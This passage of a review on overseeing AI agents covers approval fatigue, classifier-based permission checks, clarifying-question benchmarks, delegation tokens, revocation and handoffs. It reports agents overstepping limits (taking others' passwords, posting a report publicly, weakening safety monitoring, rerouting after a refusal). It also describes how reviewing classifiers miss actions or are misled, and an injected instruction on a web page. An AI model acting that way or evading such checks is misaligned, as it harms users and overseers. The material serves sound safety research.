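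Yan's experiment also suggests that people judge better when requests are few and understandable. Participants with no software background supervised a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as purchases and emails. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Based on the published figures, participants who approved each action individually blocked roughly 60 per cent of the overreaching ones, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But the proportion of overreaching actions was far higher than anyone would meet in real use, which probably kept participants alert.

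Warning people about the dangers is less promising. Wu and colleagues found that 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved some of its actions without close review. Code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

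### Automatic permission decisions

The usual remedy for approval fatigue is to have agents ask only about actions that are consequential or hard to undo. Such actions may be rare, since Anthropic estimated in its February study that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Identifying them is difficult, and developers now give most of that work to another model.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules let through actions such as reading a file or editing code inside the project. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, checks the rest before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Its first stage is fast and strict, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first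 has blocked.

In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But it increased the share of real overreaching actions that the classifier missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The test included only 52 of those overreaching actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 30 per cent.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent returns control to the user. If it is running with nobody to ask, the program ends. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for most coding, since unfinished work can usually wait.

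Having a model review an agent's actions can greatly reduce the number of interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing model allowed 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and asked the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had 720 requests. Cursor's figures, in Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, are less dramatic. Its classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 per cent of chats include at least one interruption.

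Anthropic argues that its classifier is also safer than manual approval. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed, so letting either one block a command would have raised the total to 943. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

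The experiment is strong evidence that the classifier beats a hurried person at spotting obviously dangerous commands. The evidence is weaker for careful reviewers or subtler mistakes. Anthropic conceded in its earlier account that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In Yan's experiment, where the requests were easy to understand, automatic review blocked roughly 54 per cent of overreaching actions, slightly fewer than people did.

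Automatic review has other limits. OpenAI's testers misled its reviewing model into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed. For ordinary coding, using a sandbox and a classifier, with a few well-explained requests to the user, still seems better than asking about everything. But when an action is irreversible and has serious consequences, a classifier that misses one in ten is a poor substitute for a person with time to think.

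In a third condition of Yan's experiment, participants set rules in advance, which involved no guesswork by a model. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40 per cent of overreaching actions, the lowest share of the three groups. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when asked and allowed only 15 by rule.

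It is unclear why they approved so many. They may have assumed their rules had screened out the worst actions. Like the users of Electric Elves, they would rule out a few things but wouldn't settle most decisions in advance. A "never" rule is therefore most useful for the few actions the user is certain she will never want.

### Whether agents ask at the right time

Software can recognise that an agent is about to delete a folder, but only the agent can detect that it lacks the information to tell which folder the user meant. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, tests whether agents detect such gaps. The researchers took 300 programming and database tasks that good models could already solve, and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five essential details in each. One database task refers to "quick pit stops" without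 saying how short a quick stop is.

The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplies a missing detail only if a question targets it. The agent can't ask everything at the start because most gaps show up only after it begins work. Models almost never solve these tasks without asking.

The benchmark scores questions in two ways. Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 combines them:

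Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a task has five gaps and an agent covers four of them with four questions, it scores 89 per cent. If it needs 50 questions to cover the same four, its precision falls to 8 per cent and its score to 14.5 per cent. A separate measure counts a task as solved if the agent gets it right in at least one of three attempts.

In the spring of 2026, the models' main fault was asking too little. On the database tasks, questions from the OpenAI models tested covered 14 to 23 per cent of the gaps in the information. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 59 per cent, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most database tasks, 39 per cent, but only 9 per cent of the programming tasks. When given all the information, the models solved 67 to 91 per cent of the tasks.

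Results have improved quickly since then. The table gives scores from Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking on 5 December 2026. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 65.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 62.0 |
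| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 59.0 |

The margins of error are 4 to 6 points, so the order of the top three could be chance.

A rough calculation shows what these scores imply about the models' questions. An agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task, and there are 3.8 gaps per task on average. If it resolves each gap with probability r, independently of the others, it resolves them all in one attempt with probability r³·⁸, and in at least one of three attempts with probability

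1 − (1 − r³·⁸)³

For this to equal 77 per cent, r has to be about 0.78. Claude Fable 5.2 therefore probably resolves nearly four gaps in five per attempt. (The same method predicts that Claude Opus 4.6 would solve 37 per cent of the database tasks in the spring, close to the 39 per cent it did solve. It works less well for models that rarely ask.)

Current models seem to ask too little, since even the best fail about a fifth of tasks that mostly require asking the right questions. Whether they also ask too much is harder to tell, because a model that solves a task loses nothing for asking needless questions. Some failures may be ordinary mistakes. Claude Opus 5 solves 57 per cent of tasks on HiL-Bench, while Scale Labs reports that it solves 99.4 per cent of the fully specified tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a related programming benchmark. Most of that difference presumably comes from the information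 missing from HiL-Bench tasks, but the two tests also use different tasks and software.

How much an answer helps also depends on when the agent receives it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it at a set point in the agent's work, whether or not the agent asked. The table shows the share of tool-use tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

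| When the answer arrives | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The reasoning behind the experiment is that an answer can help only with work that doesn't already depend on a wrong guess. Nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal, so an agent that has spent an hour preparing the wrong report gains little from learning what the user wanted. Data matter only to some steps, and the agent may find them by exploring. In the meeting problem, the loss came from waiting for an answer, whereas here the agent carries on and will have to discard some of its work.

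The samples are small, and the paper's summary overstates the results by claiming that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. In its coding tasks, agents that learned of a missing rule 90 per cent of the way through solved 68 per cent of the tasks, compared with 56 per cent for those that never learned it. The paper also reports a test in which three older models decided when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the models did ask, it was on average about halfway through the work, which is too late for questions about the goal. Nobody has published the same test for the models at the top of the HiL-Bench ranking.

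### Information and permission

An agent could score perfectly on HiL-Bench and still do things its user never allowed, because the simulated colleague supplies facts and never refuses an action. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure, correctly, that nobody uses a certain database, and deleting it would save money. More information would hardly change the agent's decision. But the database may belong to another team, and being confident that it is unused doesn't give the agent permission to delete it.

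Anthropic's examples of overreach are mostly of this kind. One agent couldn't log in to a service, so it searched the computer for passwords belonging to other people or other tasks. Another failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site. Each agent had understood its task and found a plausible way to finish it. In October 2026, ABC News reported that two OpenAI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

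A user may give an agent access to her whole email account so that it can find one invoice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that an agent can stay within such technical permissions and still go beyond the task. It adds that agents look for another way when a user refuses a request. This helps if she objected only to the method, but if she objected to the result, her refusal also rules out every other way of achieving it.

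When nobody answers, an agent that lacks information should behave differently from one that lacks permission. If an agent doesn't know which date format to use, it can reasonably pick one, note the choice and carry on, because the user can change it later. If it lacks permission to delete a database, waiting longer doesn't change that. The delay may be a reason to do other work in the meantime, or to have asked sooner.

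The automatic reviewers also fail most often on questions of consent. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had missed, it found that in most cases the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history, and permission for one such action doesn't cover the next. Anthropic has tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix so far has done more harm than good.

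To make consent easier to check, an approval request should state the action, what it affects, whether the user can undo it and how long the approval lasts. "Delete these 14 remote branches, once" is specific enough for a user to judge in a few seconds and for a classifier to compare with what the agent does next, while "Clean up the branches" is too vague for either.

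## Authority passed along chains of AI agents

When a coding agent asks to delete 14 branches, the user can read the request and refuse it. She has less protection when her agent delegates the task to other agents, because the one that carries it out may have no contact with her.

Suppose a user tells her assistant to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon and lets it spend up to €1,000. The assistant uses a booking agent to find a flight and hotel, and the booking agent uses a payment agent to pay the airline. Control has passed three times, but she chose only the first recipient. Machines usually reply at once, so availability matters less here than in the meeting problem. It is harder to establish whether the payment agent is competent, what it is allowed to do, and whether her wishes have reached it.

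### Choosing an agent and watching its work

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a general framework for these decisions. The paper includes no experiments, so nobody has shown that agents that follow the framework do better. It lists eleven features of a task that should influence who gets the task and on what terms. The table applies six of them to the trip.

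| Feature | In the trip | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | If she misses the flight, she misses her own talk | Pay more for a reliable agent |
| Verifiability | The airline's records show the name, date and fare | A less trusted agent may do, since the assistant can check its work |
| Reversibility | She can cancel the hotel but not the flight | Set tighter limits on paying for the flight |
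| Uncertainty | Fares and seats keep changing | Expect to revise the plan |
| Contextuality | Booking needs her passport number, but not her email | Share only what the task needs |
| Subjectivity | She wants a "pleasant" hotel | Ask her what that means |

The others are complexity, duration, cost, the resources required, and any legal or practical constraints.

Under the framework, an agent should hand over a task only if someone can check the result precisely, and should otherwise divide the task further. An assistant asked to "arrange a good trip" would therefore divide it into tasks such as "hold a seat on a flight that lands in Lisbon before noon on 3 March, for under €400". Someone still has to judge whether a cheap flight makes up for a distant hotel, and that judgement should stay with the assistant or go back to the user.

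To find a capable agent, the assistant would advertise the task, collect bids and check digital certificates of each bidder's skills. It would then agree a contract covering monitoring, verification and penalties. This could take more effort than a small task is worth, so the assistant should do small tasks itself.

The assistant learns from monitoring when to reconsider its choice. The user may change her dates, or the booking agent may overspend, stop responding or return a result that fails a check. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the response depend on whether the action can be undone. The assistant can automatically replace a booking agent that fails while searching, but it should stop or ask a person if a non-refundable payment goes wrong. They also suggest cooling-off periods, since a task could otherwise bounce between barely qualified agents.

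Under these contracts, each agent is liable to the one that delegated the task to it. If the payment agent pays for the wrong flight, the assistant holds the booking agent liable, and the booking agent seeks compensation from the payment agent. In a long chain, the user may be unable to work out whom to blame. The framework therefore adds "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from a person.

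An agent can't usefully accept liability unless a company or a deposit backs it. In the paper's sample bid, an agent offering to do a job for about $5 puts up a bond of 50 cents. A bond of about a tenth of the job's price would cover very little of a wasted air fare, so the companies that run the agents would have to be liable for the rest.

### Types and limits of delegated authority

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six types of delegation, which a user can combine.

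| Type | Example from the trip |
|---|---|
| Full | The assistant may do anything the user could do with her travel account |
| Scoped | The booking agent may reserve flights and hotels, but not change her profile |
| Conditional | The payment agent may pay only if the fare is refundable |
| Time-limited | Its authority ends at 6 pm |
| Depth-limited | The booking agent may hire a payment agent, which may hire nobody |
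| Group | Her manager and the finance office must both approve a fare above €600 |

No agent in a chain should be able to pass on more authority than it holds, a rule known as *attenuation*. If the assistant has €1,000 and gives the booking agent a limit of €700, the booking agent can give the payment agent at most €700. In this example, it gives €400 for one flight. The payment agent's real limit is the smallest limit in the chain.

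*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a way to enforce this with signed digital tokens. The software treats any request to widen authority as malformed and doesn't check whether it is justified. When an agent presents a token, the software works back from that agent to the original grant, checking every signature and limit and whether anything has been revoked. If any link is invalid, the software rejects the whole chain, even if it accepted the same chain a minute earlier.

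Checking each chain separately can still let agents overspend together. Suppose the assistant hires one agent for the flight and another for the hotel, and gives each a limit of €700. Each limit is below €1,000, but together the agents could spend €1,400, so the payment system also needs a shared running total. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one such system, which tracks budgets and past actions so it can reject forbidden combinations.

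Ibrahim and Li also require every chain to start with a person who is herself permitted to take the action. If the user's employer closes her travel account at noon, her agents lose access to it then too, whatever expiry time she gave them. Each agent must also have an active session in the right area of work. A hotel's web page might contain hidden instructions to download her company's files, but reading those instructions gives the booking agent no new permissions. The page could still lead the agent to choose a bad hotel.

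The narrowing rule needs a definition of "narrower", which Ibrahim and Li leave to whoever designs the policy. "Hotels in Lisbon" is narrower than "hotels", but neither "hotels in Lisbon" nor "hotels under €150" contains the other. An agent that holds the first can safely pass on only the part of the second that overlaps with it, hotels in Lisbon under €150. Their core model also leaves out depth limits and group approval. They explain how to add a small depth limit, but other trusted software would have to count the approvals.

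### Expiry and revocation

Expiry is the simpler way to end authority because nobody has to send a message. If the payment agent's token lasts ten minutes, a thief who steals it has at most ten minutes to use it. But a slow, legitimate payment may also run out of time.

Revoking authority may require stopping work that has already started. Suppose the booking agent orders the payment at 10:00:00, the payment agent queues it two seconds later, and the bank charges the user's card at 10:00:10.

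| When the user revokes authority | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:59:00 | The payment agent has no valid authority, so nothing is charged |
| 10:00:05 | The charge goes through unless the payment system checks her authority again just before making it |
| 10:01:00 | She has already paid and needs a refund |

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, tested revocation for the situation in the middle row, using simulated actions on a local system. In two cases, the worker program acknowledged a cancellation, but the action it had already scheduled still took effect. In a third, the system also retired the underlying authority, which prevented new grants but not the scheduled action. Four cases had a barrier at the point where the action would take effect, and the action failed in all of them, including one in which the system restarted and one in which a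 program was working from out-of-date information.

The test suite had only 17 cases and involved no outside companies. A real bank would have to provide the barrier or at least report reliably what it had done. If it did neither, Zhu and Wang would have the system report the outcome as indeterminate. The user should be told the same thing, because she may buy a second ticket if the assistant reports "cancelled" when it has confirmed only that it sent a cancellation.

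Revocation can also stop work that should continue. If a colleague has separately authorised the same booking agent, the agent should keep working for him after the user withdraws her authorisation, but it must not use his authority to pay for her ticket. Zhu and Wang therefore require the system to explicitly reassign any continuing work to an authorisation that covers it.

Revoking an agent's authority is different from shutting it down (Ferreira, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, 2026), and different parties may hold the two powers. The user can end the booking agent's right to act for her, but only the company running it can switch it off. A payment already in a bank's queue may still go through after either step. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers whether a security alert about one agent should restrict the agents it has hired before anyone revokes their credentials. For the trip, a pause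 seems sensible if the airline will hold the seat.

### What developers have built and tested

Checking a chain of authority takes very little time compared with running a language model. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, built a system of chained tokens and found that it added 2.35 milliseconds to a task in a working multi-agent setup that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. That was 0.086 per cent of the total time, which implies that the task took about 2.7 seconds. Each further delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token.

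Prakash's system rejected all 600 attacks in the test, including attempts to exceed the depth limit and to avoid leaving an audit record. It may face different attacks in use. *InterSAGE* (2026) identifies one that it doesn't catch, in which an agent's operator widens what the agent may do.

Ibrahim and Li tested speed on simulated versions of a file-sharing service and a workplace chat service, with up to 786,000 recorded relationships. Each test ran 1,000 operations. The median permission check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest system. The mean time was up to 2.2 times as long with agents as without them, because a few checks were much slower than the rest. Ibrahim and Li also proved that, under their assumptions, any agent the system authorises has a valid chain back to a permitted person.

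*AESP* (Wang, 2026) deals most directly with spending. An agent's payment must pass eight checks, including a limit per payment, a total budget, permitted hours and a review of the first payment to a new recipient. Any payment that fails a check goes to the user, who can also freeze an agent at any time. The software has 208 automated tests, but these don't show how well it stops bad payments. Wang aims to block at least 90 per cent of unauthorised payments while holding up at most 5 per cent of legitimate ones. The paper describes how to test this but gives no results. The checks also don't protect the user if an agent can reach the payment-signing software directly.

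The measured delays are too small to justify leaving out such checks. It is less certain that people will set sensible limits, since many Claude Code users wrote a rule that allowed any Python script.

### Lost conditions

A valid chain of tokens can carry the user's spending limit to the payment agent while her other instructions get lost. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how this happens in 1,296 simulated office tasks with six model configurations. In each task, a reviewing model correctly recognised that an action must not go ahead, for example because an approval was missing. A model then wrote a handoff, and another model chose what to do without seeing the full record.

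No forbidden action followed when the handoff copied the restriction intact. When the handoff left the problem for someone else to resolve, the restriction lost its force in 76.7 per cent of cases, and the next model chose a forbidden action in 60.8 per cent. Repeated summarising weakened 97.2 per cent of restrictions but led to forbidden actions less often (31.9 per cent).

In one comparison, the model chose the forbidden action in 81.2 per cent of cases when the handoff was damaged, and still did so in 73.4 per cent when the researchers added the missing requirement. Adding an explicit label to stop cut this to zero. For the trip, "do not pay until the user confirms this fare" is therefore a much better handoff than "the user has not confirmed this fare".

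These rates are a poor guide to how often agents lose restrictions in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the handoffs to put pressure on the restrictions, and the receiving model had instructions not to stop for mere caveats. But the repair takes little effort, and so does a second safeguard they tested. In a separate comparison, telling the receiving model to check authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent, even though the handoffs were still faulty.

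Some information is missing because nobody asked for it. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a lead agent passed coding work to other agents, and 29 of 54 finished programs broke the required format for exchanging data. In 25 of the 29, the lead agent had never obtained the details of that format, so better handoffs would not have helped.

### Duplicated work

An agent that takes over unfinished work may repeat what the previous one did. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 programming tasks and had another agent continue from the same files. Some of the new agents got only the files, while others also got notes or a full log of the earlier work. The table compares agents that got only the files with those that also got the full log, counting each action or tool result as a step.

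| New agent's model | Median steps, files only | Median steps, full log | Tasks solved, files only | Tasks solved, full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 | 41 | 46.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemma | 49 | 21 | 42.5% | 49.2% |
| Devstral | 175 | 73 | 34.3% | 49.2% |

When the new agent received notes instead of the full log, its first prompt was about a ninth as long, and it still took 20 to 46 per cent fewer steps than when it received only the files. All three models were fairly small, so stronger ones may reconstruct missing history more easily.

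An agent that takes over a task and repeats a software test wastes some computing time, but one that repeats a payment charges the user twice. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. If its successor starts again, it pays the invoice a second time. If the successor sees the payment and declares the job finished, it never sends the receipt.

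The suggested remedy is to record which steps are settled and which remain, and to do this before the successor proposes anything. Software then compares the successor's whole plan with that record and counts a step as done only when there is a real receipt for it. Across five test environments, a cheap model and a stronger one using this handover together achieved 70.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.6 per cent for the stronger model alone, at about a third of the cost. But an audit found that the records had captured only 62 of 68 outstanding changes, and a plan that passes a comparison with an incomplete record can still leave work undone.

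If the assistant replaces its payment agent halfway through the trip, the new agent should therefore receive a record such as "flight paid, receipt attached; hotel not paid", and it has to act on that record. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tests finding earlier information and using it correctly as separate abilities, because an agent that can do the first may fail at the second.

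### No agent in charge

Every agent can do its own job well and the user can still end up with a bad trip. The flight may land at eleven at night when the hotel's reception closes at ten, even though neither booking is wrong by itself. The crews over Überlingen had conflicting instructions, but in this case it may be that no agent was told to compare the two bookings.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The task tested which goal the agents would give up.

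The teams' software caught far fewer cases with some models. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two other Claude models. Teams were less likely to test the complete system, notice the harm and try to fix it, and these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap.

The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let that agent change any part of it, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, nor did telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety. On a second task, a news recommender, the gap was smaller and the first remedy worked for most models, but the three behaviours explained the gap less well.

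Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a related problem with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which sometimes accepted other agents' answers instead of working out their own. For the trip, the assistant is the obvious agent to put in charge. It should have to check the whole itinerary before anyone pays, and it needs the authority to change either booking.

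### What a valid credential doesn't prove

Chains of credentials show permission but not competence or faithful intent, which is the main objection to relying on them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls one form of this the "transitive delegation problem". Suppose a user asks her assistant for a refundable flight, the assistant shortens this to "a flight under €400", and the payment agent buys a non-refundable ticket for €380. Every signature is valid and every limit holds, but the user wouldn't consider the purchase one she had authorised.

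The objection is correct, but the credentials still have some use. They can limit the loss to €400, even though they can't ensure that the payment agent buys the right ticket. The three usual replies are meant to supply what credentials leave out.

**Reputation** is evidence of competence. The assistant could prefer a payment agent with 1,000 successful payments and no known errors. By the calculation used for the Utah prescriptions, that record rules out only an error rate above about 0.3 per cent, and it is weak evidence of how well the agent pays for flights if most of the payments were for train tickets. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents could build a good record by accepting only easy jobs, and suggest separate credentials for separate skills.

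Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that an operator could also replace an agent's model while keeping the agent's name and record. They propose tying an agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, regular checks of its behaviour and a responsible person. The behavioural checks will miss a change that doesn't affect what they measure.

**Verification** works better for the trip, because the airline's records can settle most questions. Under the framework, the assistant would rely on a signed report in which the booking agent vouches for the payment agent. The signature proves who made the report but not that it is true, so the assistant should also look up the reservation with the airline while the seat is on hold. After a non-refundable payment, the check would be too late to prevent a loss.

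Tokens can also pass on the user's intent. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each token contains a statement of that intent, the permitted actions, the expiry time and a link to the previous token. The payment agent could then see the word "refundable" even if the assistant's summary left it out, though the token wouldn't include a wish that the user never stated.

**Human checkpoints** can catch such wishes, but they again depend on a person being available. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the €380 flight is wrong, and that the user would always notice the mistake if asked. Asking her saves €7.60 on average, which is worth a minute of her time. Asking about a €15 taxi saves 30 cents, which probably isn't worth a minute. If she takes five hours to answer and the fare rises by €2 an hour, waiting costs €10, so asking about the flight isn't worthwhile either.

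Like postponing the meeting, a free 24-hour hold on the fare gives her time to reply, without raising the price. The assistant should therefore have the booking agent hold the seat, check the whole itinerary, and ask her once, in a message that gives the fare, dates and refund terms. If she doesn't answer before the hold expires, the assistant should let the seat go unless she has already authorised that purchase.
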